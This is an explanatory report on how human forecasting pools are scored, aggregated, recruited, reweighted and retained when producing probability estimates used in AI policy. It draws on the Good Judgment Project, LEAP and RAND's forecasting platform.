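# Keeping Human Forecasting Communities Engaged and Accurate for AI Governance

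## What a forecasting community is and how its numbers reach AI policy

A forecasting community is a group of people who put probabilities on future events, revise them as news comes in, and receive a score once the outcome is clear. The events may be elections, wars or changes in oil prices, but questions about artificial intelligence are increasingly common. They ask how well AI systems will do on a given test by a given year, how much electricity they will use, or whether one of them will cause a disaster. An organiser collects the answers and publishes one number per question. Governments, AI companies and grantmakers consult these numbers because many events that matter to AI policy have never happened, so nobody can calculate their risk from past frequency.

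A *forecaster pool* is everyone, paid or volunteer, whose forecasts a platform, tournament or panel collects. The *aggregate* is the single number computed from those forecasts. A minister or funder usually sees only the aggregate, even though it depends on who was in the pool at the time as well as on the evidence.

### Kinds of forecaster pool

Forecasting pools differ in who may join and what members receive. Metaculus, an online platform with thousands of forecasters, is an open volunteer pool. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, anyone can sign up and submit a probability. Forecasters can also post their reasoning for others to criticise. Some tournaments on the site offer cash prizes, but much of the forecasting there earns only a public track record.

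An organiser who cannot rely on volunteers can pay for completed forecasts. Researchers often hire crowd workers for this through online labour marketplaces, where people do short tasks for a fee. Other paid pools are more specialised. The Social Science Prediction Platform offers graduate students, faculty and other researchers $200 for their first six months if they complete forecasts for 80% of the projects posted (*About the Forecasting Panel*). Such a payment gets more forecasts completed but does not by itself make them careful, and the platform reserves the right to disqualify people who do not engage with the surveys.

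A third option is a small team of people with proven records. Many of these are *superforecasters*, people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Metaculus keeps its own group of Pro Forecasters, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten of them finished in a statistical tie with the ten best AI forecasting bots. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that hiring superforecasters for a problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

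Organizers of expert panels choose members for their standing in a field instead of their forecasting record. The main current example for AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, with superforecasters and members of the public as comparison groups. They sought out experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that one-off expert surveys suffer from framing effects, selection bias and anchoring. Surveying the same people repeatedly at least allows researchers to see who changed their mind, but it doesn't correct selection bias,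 so a panel that leans one way at the start will continue to do so.

In prediction markets, traders buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. Some markets use real money, including Polymarket, a large one, and others use a virtual currency. The price combines the traders' forecasts, so if a share that pays one dollar trades at 43 cents, the implied chance of the event is about 43%. Traders who stake more move the price more, which gives extra weight to those who are confident or wealthy, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a large stake reflects confidence or wealth.

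### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that a government will pass an AI bill this year scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the bill passes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which is a convenient baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

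Older papers often use a version of the Brier score that adds the squared errors for both outcomes, "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 to 2. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a 90% forecast, which scores 0.02 if the event occurs and 1.62 if it does not. The version that counts only the squared error for "yes" gives the same forecast 0.01 or 0.81. Anyone comparing scores from two sources needs to check which version each one used.

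One score is weak evidence of skill, since a good forecaster who says 80% should be wrong one time in five. Even a handful of scores can mislead. The day after the US elections of November 2026, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reported an average Brier score of 0.086 for the company's superforecasters over 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket. These figures assumed that the Democrat would win Alaska, which was still uncalled. If the Republican won, both scores would rise, but the superforecasters would stay ahead. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result. The 16 races also amount to fewer than 16 independent tests. In Iowa, Ohio and Michigan the superforecasters gave the Democrat better odds than the market did, and all three Democrats won, so much of the gap could come from a single lean toward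 Democrats that proved correct that night.

A score also has to encourage honesty. Under a *proper scoring rule*, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards the probability placed on whatever happened, so that higher is better. This rule rewards exaggeration. The chance of rolling a six with a fair die is about 17%, but a forecaster who reports 5% will average 0.80 points, compared with 0.72 for reporting 17%.

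The Brier score does not have this fault, and a line of algebra shows why. Let *p* be the forecaster's true belief and *q* the number they report. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term on the right depends only on the belief, so the forecaster cannot change it by reporting a different number. The first term is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so shading the report up or down worsens the expected score. For the die, an honest 17% gives an expected score of about 0.139, while 5% gives about 0.153 and 30% about 0.157.

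Metaculus uses scores based on the logarithm of the probability placed on the actual outcome. This rule is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. By Metaculus's figures, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 points if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not. Properness concerns expected scores, so it applies to people who are trying to get a good score on average, and a prize or a reputation can give them other aims.

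### Combining many forecasts into one

Suppose three people answer 80%, 60% and 20%. The mean is about 53%, and the median, the middle value, is 60%. If the third person drops from 20% to 1%, the mean falls to 47% but the median stays at 60%. Organisers who worry about careless or eccentric answers therefore tend to prefer medians. Murphy and colleagues report medians for most questions but use means when panelists divide 100% among several scenarios, because the medians of the separate scenarios may not add up to 100%.

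Many organisers also give recent forecasts more weight, because a forecast from March may predate news that everybody had by June. Metaculus publishes a median weighted by recency, and a forecast there stands until its author updates or withdraws it. In the platform's own illustration, which uses the same three numbers, the aggregate drops to 50% when the person at 60% withdraws. That is halfway between the two remaining forecasts, neither of which has changed. This is a *composition effect*, a change in the aggregate caused by a change in who is forecasting rather than by anyone changing their mind.

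Organisers can also give more weight to people with better track records, expecting them to stay accurate. Metaculus computed a second aggregate of this kind for years and retired it in November 2024. On questions that resolved in 2021, this complicated model was only slightly more accurate than the ordinary recency-weighted median, with a Brier score of 0.107 against 0.108.

The last common method, *extremizing*, pushes the aggregate away from 50% and towards 0 or 100%. The justification is that each forecaster has only part of the available information and hedges accordingly, so the average understates what the group knows. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, describe the version that worked best in their research. In outline, it converts each probability to odds, takes the geometric mean of the odds, and raises the result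 to an exponent estimated from data. For example, an average of 70% corresponds to odds of 2.33 to 1. An exponent of 2 changes the odds to 5.44 to 1, or about 84%, and an exponent of roughly 2.6 gives 90%.

The argument is weaker when forecasters have all read the same few reports, since there is less scattered information to recover. The exponent is also hard to estimate for long-range forecasts, because doing so requires past questions with known answers over a similar time span. A pool forecasting the year 2050 has none, so its organisers must either use an exponent estimated from short-term questions or leave the aggregate unadjusted.

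### The Good Judgment Project

Much of this practice goes back to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. From 2011 to 2015 it sponsored forecasting tournaments on world events. Five university-based groups each recruited forecasters and submitted forecasts every day, and an independent evaluator scored them, according to a US government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*. One group, the Good Judgment Project, recruited through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Entrants needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. The first season began with 2,246 participants. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone while seeing the crowd's forecasts, to join a team,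 or to trade in a prediction market, and gave some of the non-traders about 45 minutes of training. The project used leader boards to encourage competition, but at the end of the first year it paid $150 to everyone who met the minimum participation requirement, whatever their accuracy.

The project won, and *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that its best algorithms beat the simple average of a control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. The paper credits roughly 10% each to better recruits, to training, and to teamwork and markets, and 35% to statistical aggregation. The control group's forecasts came from untrained people working alone and were combined by an unweighted average, which left more room for improvement than a recency-weighted median would have. After each season the project moved its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams, and these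 superforecasters stayed accurate instead of slipping back towards the average. Later platforms adopted most of the design: broad recruitment, proper scores, forecasts that stand until their authors revise them, public rankings, and the promotion of the best performers. IARPA (2017) released the project's data publicly, which let other researchers test their own methods on it. Good Judgment Inc., the commercial successor, still recruits superforecasters from an open tournament.

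### From the aggregate to a decision about AI

Forecasts can reach decisions about AI by several routes. AI companies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and a forecast of when models will reach them indicates how long the company has to prepare. In government, forecasts can enter the briefings that analysts write for officials. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes that US intelligence analysts use forecasting to supplement established methods such as scenario planning. International safety reports, which summarise the science for many governments, can cite aggregate forecasts where direct evidence is lacking. Grantmakers can use forecasts to decide which risks to fund work on, and they also fund forecasting itself, as Open Philanthropy did when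 it helped to fund LEAP. A forecast can reach decision-makers by any of these routes without changing what they decide. At a conference session reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute urged researchers to start from the questions policymakers care about rather than from the academic literature.

Most of those questions take a long time to resolve, and the tournaments offer limited guidance on them. Crowds have a respectable record on questions that have resolved. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that, across about a million resolved questions and contracts, collective forecasts generally matched the rate at which events occurred, though with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. But questions in the Good Judgment Project's first two years stayed open for an average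 of 102 days, and for 418 at most. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* criticises IARPA's organisers for favouring questions that were easy to write and resolve, at the expense of policy relevance. By contrast, the LEAP survey of May and June 2026 asked experts about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, by dates as distant as 2100, which few of them will live to see. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

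The pool of forecasters also keeps changing. Four of the five IARPA teams had trouble recruiting and retaining enough people, although the work took only about an hour a week. Many Good Judgment volunteers put in dozens of hours a week for a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards, so money can hardly have been the attraction. But Philip Tetlock, who co-led the project, said at the Harvard session that high-status forecasters gain little from stating explicit numbers because "the best they can do is tie."

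A change in who takes part can change the aggregate forecast because different groups hold different views. In the same 2026 survey, respondents estimated the probability that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. If a pool shifted from mostly members of the public to mostly superforecasters, its aggregate forecast could therefore double without anyone revising their forecast. An official who saw only the aggregate could not tell whether it had risen because of this shift or because of news about AI.

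## Recruiting forecasters and checking who accepts

The aggregate forecast depends on whom the organiser invites and on who accepts, because some kinds of people accept far more readily than others. Deciding whom to invite usually means trading off cost, accuracy, knowledge of AI and standing with the officials who will read the result.

### Whom to invite

Members of the public are the easiest to recruit in large numbers. *ForecastBench* (2024), which compares AI systems' forecasts with people's, recruited 500 people through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, an online labour marketplace. Each person spent an hour on 20 questions from a set of 200, so each question received about 50 forecasts. The study also recruited 39 superforecasters, who had nine days for their 20 questions and could read one another's reasoning from about halfway through. Each question received an average of only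 eight responses from this group. Eight careful forecasts may well be more accurate than 50 hasty ones, but the result then depends heavily on which eight people the organiser recruited.

Proven forecasters tend to work harder. In the LEAP surveys, Murphy and colleagues found that the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, about twice as long as the median expert and three times as long as the median member of the public. They removed 35 members of the public and two experts who rushed and also wrote almost nothing to explain their answers. Most of LEAP's public sample had proved diligent in earlier studies, so an organiser who hires crowd workers without such a history should expect careless answers more often.

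Named experts are also attractive because officials can look them up and judge their standing, whereas an anonymous crowd has only its past scores to go on. LEAP includes 12 people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and 20 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia. Experts know the subject too, though it is less clear that this makes them better at forecasting it. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that both domain experts and superforecasters substantially underestimated AI progress in their institute's earlier work.

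A more recent LEAP survey supports the same conclusion. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in April and May 2026, panelists forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The expert and superforecaster medians were less than half an hour above that result, with more than seven months of the year left. The groups differed more about when AI would manage eight-hour tasks. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public, so an organiser could move the published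 date by nine years just by choosing whom to invite.

### What predicts a forecaster's accuracy

*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews more than 40 measures for identifying accurate forecasters and sorts them into five groups, roughly from most to least closely related to forecasting skill. The first group measures past accuracy. The second measures how close a person's forecasts are to the consensus, and the third measures behaviour on the platform, such as how often people update and how much time they spend there. The fourth consists of psychological tests, including tests of numeracy, pattern recognition and open-mindedness. The fifth covers subject expertise, measured by knowledge tests, degrees, citation counts or self-ratings.

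That order is awkward for expert panels, which recruit largely on citations and job titles. But much of the evidence comes from geopolitical tournaments, and knowledge may matter more in a technical field. The relationships are also correlations, so telling a mediocre forecaster to update more often will not necessarily make them accurate.

Past accuracy takes some care to measure, because people choose different questions and some questions are harder than others. One remedy is to compare each person with everyone else who answered the same question:

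standardised score = (person's Brier score − average Brier score on the question) / standard deviation of the scores on the question.

Someone who scores 0.20 where the average is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.10 gets a standardised score of −1, which is good because lower is better. A more elaborate method, borrowed from exam design, gives more weight to questions that separate strong forecasters from weak ones. Organisers can also calculate how much worse the aggregate forecast would be without a given person. This differs from individual accuracy, as Atanasov and Himmelstein show with an example of 20 equally skilled forecasters, 19 of whom give the same answer. The twentieth may be the most useful member, because the others mostly duplicate one another.

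Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend that organisers with enough resources follow the Good Judgment Project's example by starting with thousands of people, asking at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the top 2%. A rough calculation shows why so many questions are needed. Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is better than another's by 0.02 on average, and the gap on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.1. After 16 questions, the standard error of the average gap is 0.1/√16 = 0.025, which is larger than the gap itself. After 100 questions it is 0.01, half the gap, and the difference starts to be distinguishable from luck.

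Few people build up such a record quickly. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) describes a geopolitical tournament with 166 questions between September 2011 and May 2013. The median participant answered 36 of them, and a quarter answered 14 or fewer. Building a record on AI questions takes even longer because many will not resolve for years.

The measures further down the list are useful mainly because they are available sooner. Psychological tests can identify promising people before they make any forecasts. Closeness to the consensus can also be measured before any questions resolve, but it is reliable only if the consensus is unbiased. In a pool biased toward predicting fast or slow AI progress, people who share that bias would score higher than those who might correct it.

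Murphy and colleagues provide some evidence on whether selecting accurate forecasters would change forecasts about AI. They had earlier accuracy scores for 832 members of LEAP's public sample, based on 24 questions about events less than six months away. They split these people into a more accurate and a less accurate half and compared the two on 68 forecasts about AI. The more accurate half expected significantly less progress in 28% of cases and significantly more in 22%, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. Across questions, the correlation between past accuracy and the AI forecast ranged from −0.2 to 0.27, so accuracy explained at most about 7% of the variation. A score based on 24 questions is a noisy measure of skill, which would make any real relationship look weaker, but there was no sign of a group of good forecasters with a very different view of AI.

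### LEAP's invitations

Recruiting experts starts with a list of people to approach, which survey researchers call a *sampling frame*. LEAP's frame covered four fields. For computer science, the researchers chose the most-cited authors on AI, including a separate group of younger ones, and the lead authors on the best-reviewed papers at two major conferences. The economists were mostly leading authors on technology and growth, along with members of an existing panel of prominent US economists. For industry, the researchers chose contributors to recent models at 20 leading AI labs and randomly selected technical staff at heavily funded AI companies. For policy, they randomly selected up to five research staff from each of 62 think tanks or AI programmes within them.

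This gave 1,773 names. Too few of them joined, so the researchers expanded the frame to 4,013, partly by approaching more people at think tanks with low response rates. Of those 4,013 people, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey.

Household surveys can also have response rates this low. NORC, a US survey organisation, runs a national panel recruited from a random sample of households. In one of its surveys, 24.9% of those approached had joined the panel and 31.0% of the panelists selected completed the questionnaire, giving an overall response rate of 7.7%.

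Experts seem even less likely to take part when the task is longer. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, offered experts $100 an hour for a survey that took eight hours on average. Of the 4,866 experts they contacted, 147 finished it.

| Survey | Group | Approached | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | Computer scientists | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
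| LEAP | Economists | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| LEAP | AI industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| LEAP | AI policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| LEAP | Superforecasters | 67 | 60 | 90% |
| Economic effects of AI | All experts | 4,866 | 147 | 3.0% |
| Economic effects of AI | Superforecasters | 54 | 38 | 70% |
| Economic effects of AI | General public | 1,395 | 401 | 29% |

The high acceptance rates for superforecasters are only limited reassurance. These people volunteered for a forecasting tournament years ago and have stayed in touch since, so most of those likely to refuse had never joined or had dropped out long before either survey began.

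LEAP's full panel includes 59 experts from outside the frame. Most of them probably came through referrals, since the researchers let invitees recommend colleagues and approached 172 people this way. Referrals can fill a panel with like-minded friends, so the researchers asked people to name two colleagues they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

### Who said yes

The people who joined LEAP resembled the frame in most respects. They were slightly younger (37 on average, compared with 40) and more likely to live in North America (67%, compared with 60%). The shares of men and of people with postgraduate degrees were almost the same in both groups.

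The differences were much larger for two groups. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, made up 14% of the frame but 28% of respondents. Many effective altruists work on catastrophic risks from AI, so their views could differ from other experts'. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of the frame but 8% of respondents. Taken at face value, these figures imply that people with ties to effective altruism were about 2.4 times as likely to join as everyone else, while lab employees were about 0.4 times as likely.

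The first figure needs some caution because Murphy and colleagues defined ties to effective altruism broadly. They counted anyone whose employer had received funding from the movement, whose work focused on AI safety, or who described themselves as close to the movement. If some panelists disclosed that closeness only after joining, part of the gap would exist because the researchers knew more about them than about the people who never replied.

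The shortage of lab employees is harder to dismiss. They see unreleased models, so without them the panel may lack information that no other group can supply. Even those who join cannot always help, because several panelists skip questions on which they have inside information.

Eminent people also seem harder to recruit. The top-cited computer scientists who joined LEAP averaged 120,000 citations, compared with 148,000 for those invited. The gap was wider among the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed: 26% of participants had more than 20 years' experience, compared with 57% of the sampling frame, and 10% had at least 10,000 citations, compared with 26%. An organiser may therefore advertise a panel by citing the famous people it invited, but end up with a more junior group.

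### Reweighting the panel

Murphy and colleagues corrected for these differences by *raking*, a standard method in opinion polling. Researchers give each respondent a weight, then adjust the weights until the sample matches the frame on several traits at once. In a two-trait example with 100 respondents in LEAP's proportions, 28 have ties to effective altruism and eight work at a top lab. The example assumes that two people belong to both groups.

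1. Everyone starts with a weight of 1.
2. People with ties to effective altruism should make up 14% of the total but make up 28%. Their weights are multiplied by 0.14/0.28 = 0.5, and everyone else's by 0.86/0.72, or about 1.19.
3. Lab employees now hold about 8.2% of the total weight and should hold 18%. Their weights go up by a factor of about 2.2, and everyone else's fall by a factor of about 0.89.
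4. The last step has disturbed the earlier match, and the share with ties to effective altruism is now 13.8%. The researcher repeats both adjustments until neither share moves.

By the end, a lab employee with no ties to effective altruism counts as about 2.6 people, while someone with such ties who works outside the labs counts as about 0.45.

LEAP's researchers weighted the panel by raking on eight traits: experience, age, ties to effective altruism, gender, continent, education, field and employment at a top lab. They took most targets from the original frame of 1,773, but gave each field a quarter of the weight. After weighting, 12% of the panel had ties to effective altruism and 16% worked at a top lab, close to the targets but not exact. The correction for lab employment relies on only a couple of dozen respondents to represent all the lab employees who didn't take part.

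Reweighting the experts' forecasts barely changed the headline results. For each forecast, Murphy and colleagues divided the change in the experts' median by the standard deviation of the forecasts. In each of the first three surveys, the typical change was zero. The largest shifts were 0.38 standard deviations downward and 0.28 upward, so a few forecasts depended noticeably on the weights. People with ties to effective altruism may have been heavily overrepresented, but this evidently did not change most of the medians much.

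The same may not hold for other panels. Karger and colleagues reweighted their economists on only two traits, experience and continent. The economists had forecast what share of American adults would be working or looking for work in 2050 if AI progress were rapid. Weighting lowered their median from 58% to 55%. The current figure is about 62%, so the predicted fall grew from roughly four points to seven. The researchers note that even the larger shifts from reweighting lie well within the forecasters' own range of uncertainty, but a reader who sees only the median would draw a different conclusion.

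### Traits nobody measured

Raking can only correct for traits that the researchers recorded. Let *r* be each person's probability of accepting an invitation and *y* the forecast that person would give. The average among people who accept is then expected to differ from the average of the whole frame by approximately

Cov(*r*, *y*) / average *r*.

The bias from people declining to take part equals the covariance between their willingness to take part and their beliefs, divided by the average acceptance rate. If willingness and beliefs are unrelated, the covariance is zero and even a 3% acceptance rate causes no bias. If they are related, a lower acceptance rate makes the bias larger for the same covariance.

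Suppose half of a sampling frame expects fast AI progress and would give some event a 60% chance, while the other half would give it 20%. The average forecast across the whole frame is 40%. If 10% of the first half accept and only 5% of the second, two-thirds of the panel will be people who expect fast progress, and the panel's average will be about 47%. Raking on age, country and employer won't change that average if the two halves have the same mix of ages, countries and employers.

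This is a realistic worry for AI panels. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype may see little point in answering monthly questions about it. The opposite error could also occur if the people who expect the fastest progress are too busy building AI systems to reply. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their traits may not capture all the variation in opinion, so the small effect of their weights is good evidence about the traits they measured but weak evidence about any others.

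Ordinary demographic data may not explain who replies to an invitation. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers wrote in 2019 to 352 people who had answered an AI survey three years earlier, and 84 responded. None of the demographic traits on record had a statistically significant association with responding. The sample was too small to detect modest differences, but weighting the responses by those traits would probably have corrected very little of any bias from non-response. An organiser can learn more by including one short forecasting question in the invitation, since some people who decline to join a monthly panel may still answer it. Their answers would give at least a rough idea of how people who decline differ from those who join.

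### Open platforms and small workshops

Open platforms have no list of invitees, so nobody can calculate an acceptance rate or compare the members with a sampling frame. RAND, the policy research organisation, describes the forecasters on its now-closed public forecasting platform as several thousand analysts, subject experts and members of the public. The description doesn't include the size of each group, so the crowd could have been mostly professional analysts or mostly hobbyists.

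Metaculus raises the same difficulty. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a critical forum post, describes the platform as heavily used by effective altruists and by readers of LessWrong, a discussion site where many people expect human-level AI soon. This is one critic's impression rather than a count, but LEAP found the same trait at twice its expected level. LEAP's researchers could measure the excess and reduce its weight, whereas Metaculus's recency-weighted median does not correct for it. Platforms could ask new members about their work and affiliations at registration, which would at least allow a later check.

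At the other extreme, an organiser can handpick a small group and have them talk. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise. Anderson-Samways and Delaney used a variant called the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*. They brought six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy together for three hours and gave them data on comparable past innovations. The group estimated a 34% chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold.

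Mixing skilled forecasters with subject experts is a sensible way to avoid choosing between skill and knowledge, and it costs far less than a standing panel. But in a group of 11, replacing one person who says 10% with another who says 80% moves the mean by more than six percentage points. Nonresponse is also harder to correct in a small group. For a Delphi study described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), researchers could identify only 32 suitable experts, and 15 replied. Both government experts took part, but only five of the 12 academics did. Raking 15 people on several traits would give some of them very large weights.

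The only way for an organiser to test whether a workshop of this kind forecasts better than an open crowd is to ask both the same questions at the same time. One question would give very little evidence, and the question about a government AI project may not resolve for years.

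## Measuring who stays and finding out why people leave

Organisers who recruit a balanced pool of forecasters also have to retain it. Members lose interest, change jobs or run out of time, and those who remain may think differently about AI from those who left. Good records show how fast a pool is shrinking and which groups it is losing, but finding out why people leave usually takes experiments, which are much rarer.

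### What to record

*Retention* is the share of an original group still taking part at a later date. *Attrition* is the share that has left, so a panel that has kept 80% of its original members has an attrition rate of 20%. Because both rates are based on a fixed starting group, they have to be calculated separately for people who joined at different times.

Suppose 1,000 people join a platform in its first year, 600 in its second and 400 in its third. Of each year's newcomers, 40% are still active a year later and 20% after two years.

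| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, joined in year 1 | 1,000 | 400 | 200 |
| Active, joined in year 2 | – | 600 | 240 |
| Active, joined in year 3 | – | – | 400 |
| All active forecasters | 1,000 | 1,000 | 840 |
| Accounts ever opened | 1,000 | 1,600 | 2,000 |

The number of accounts doubles while the number of active forecasters falls by 16%. The number of accounts cannot fall, because it still includes people who have stopped forecasting. The organiser also has to define "active", since one forecast in the past year is a much easier requirement to meet than one in the past month.

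The number of forecasts per active member shows whether those who remain are forecasting more or less. A few enthusiasts can raise this average, so the organiser should also record the share of forecasts made by the most active tenth of members. The update rate measures how often people revise their forecasts, which matters because an old forecast can stay in the aggregate long after its author has lost interest.

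### A growing user count on RAND's platform

These measures diverged on the public platform that RAND eventually closed. The platform began in 2020 as Foretell, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, became INFER in 2022 under a University of Maryland research centre, and took RAND's name in 2024. INFER (2022) reported more than 2,000 contributors in January 2022. By December, INFER's *A look back at 2022 and where we’re headed* (2022) reported more than 2,500 users. The closing archive of the RAND Forecasting Initiative lists 3,433 forecasters, who made 200,901 forecasts over seven seasons.

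Far fewer people took part in any one year. Of the 2,500 users in 2022, about 900 were active. One member's record on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site lists how many people were ranked for accuracy each season: 152 in 2020, 397 in 2021, 450 in 2022, 375 in 2023 and 167 in 2024. The 2024 figure may date from before the season ended, and a later profile on the same site shows a member in 228th place, so numbers may have recovered in 2025. Even the 450 people ranked in 2022 are only 13% of the final total of 3,433.

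The platform's own announcements emphasised growth. INFER's *Looking back* (2023) reported 30% more forecasts than in 2022 and 36% more per forecaster, which means the number of forecasters fell by about 4% (1.30 / 1.36 ≈ 0.96). About 17% of the 2023 community were first-timers, so 83% had forecast before. If these percentages cover the same people, at most 79% of the 2022 forecasters came back (0.96 × 0.83), and fewer if some of the returners had skipped 2022. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) then reported 32,565 forecasts in total, roughly a quarter fewer than in 2023.

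In 2022 the platform paid 86 Pro Forecasters, selected for their performance. They were slightly less than a tenth of the active forecasters but made nearly 20,000 of the year's 33,000 forecasts, or about 60%. The Pros averaged around 230 forecasts each, compared with about 16 for everyone else, so the platform average of 37 describes neither group well. If a few dozen Pros had left, the platform would have lost much of its output with hardly any change in the number of users.

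Participation was even thinner on individual topics. In autumn 2024, 12 of the top 20 people on the leaderboard for the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence* topic had forecast only one question. Two others had forecast at least 19 questions each, and together they accounted for well over half of the group's total. An official might reasonably have mistaken the leaderboard for a list of the platform's best AI forecasters, when most of the top 20 were there because of one good forecast.

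Forecasters can also keep a high rank after they become less active. Samotsvety, a small forecasting team, reports in *Team achievements* that it finished first among the platform's teams in 2020 and 2021. Its three members came fifth, sixth and seventh individually in 2020, and the team took four of the top five places in 2021. It was still first in September 2022, although it says it had reduced its participation. The same names did recur at the top, but a leaderboard alone would not have shown that these forecasters were doing less.

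Other members forecast heavily for a short time and then stop. The member in 228th place made 35 forecasts on 31 questions, and earned a badge in September 2025 for making at least 20 in a month. The member's profile later showed no forecasts for three months. An annual count of active forecasters doesn't distinguish this person from someone who has forecast every week. INFER's main measure of updating has a similar weakness, because it includes anyone who revised at least one forecast during the year. More than 60% of its forecasters did so in 2023. The share of open forecasts revised in the past month would better measure how current the aggregate is.

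### Returning members in the Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project ran for four seasons, long enough to see how many people returned. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) analysed the project's experiment on training for people who forecast alone, including only those who attempted more than 30 questions in a season.

| Season | Untrained | Trained | Total | Had taken part before |
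|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 152 | 232 | 384 | – |
| 2012–13 | 194 | 205 | 399 | 301 (75%) |
| 2013–14 | 116 | 97 | 213 | 109 (51%) |
| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 233 | 26 (11%) |

The last column measures the share of returning forecasters in each season's group, not retention. That share can fall sharply because many people left or because many newcomers joined. The organisers also moved people between groups. The untrained group of the second season included 148 returners, while the whole untrained group a year earlier had 152 people. If all the returners had come from that group, retention would have been 97%, which is hard to believe, so some probably came from other parts of the project. In the final season the project ran another experiment with 1,850 people, 39% of whom had taken part the year before. The share of returning forecasters in 2014–15 is therefore either 11% or 39%, depending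 on the experiment.

Not everyone who disappeared had chosen to leave. The project promoted its top 2% to the superforecaster teams and did not invite back people who had fallen below the participation threshold. An organiser should record promotions, exclusions and resignations separately, because promotion takes the best forecasters out of the ordinary group, exclusion takes out the least active, and resignation could take out anyone.

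### Expert panels

Experts seem harder to keep than superforecasters. The clearest case is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which asked both groups about long-run threats to humanity, including AI, and lost 19% of its superforecasters and 51% of its experts. Participants spent several months forecasting, writing out their reasoning and debating in teams. One plausible explanation for the difference is that superforecasters already see tournaments as a normal use of their free time, whereas experts have to justify taking time from demanding jobs. The experts who stayed may also have been unusually open to this kind of exercise, in which case their forecasts represent the profession less well than the original list of participants would suggest.

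LEAP, the monthly panel on AI, requires less of its participants, with five or six questions per survey. Murphy and colleagues describe it as a follow-up to that tournament, without teams or debate, partly because debate had not generally resolved disagreements. The table below combines their figures with the counts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on the second survey.

| Group | Completed any of Waves 1–3 | Completed Wave 2 | Share | Fall from Wave 2 to Wave 3 |
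|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 63 | 83% | 4.7% |
| AI industry | 76 | 57 | 75% | 5.3% |
| Economists | 68 | 60 | 88% | 1.7% |
| AI policy | 119 | 97 | 82% | 7.2% |
| All experts | 339 | 277 | 82% | about 5% |
| Superforecasters | 60 | 58 | 97% | 3.5% |
| General public | 1,400 | 1,022 | 73% | 3.8% |

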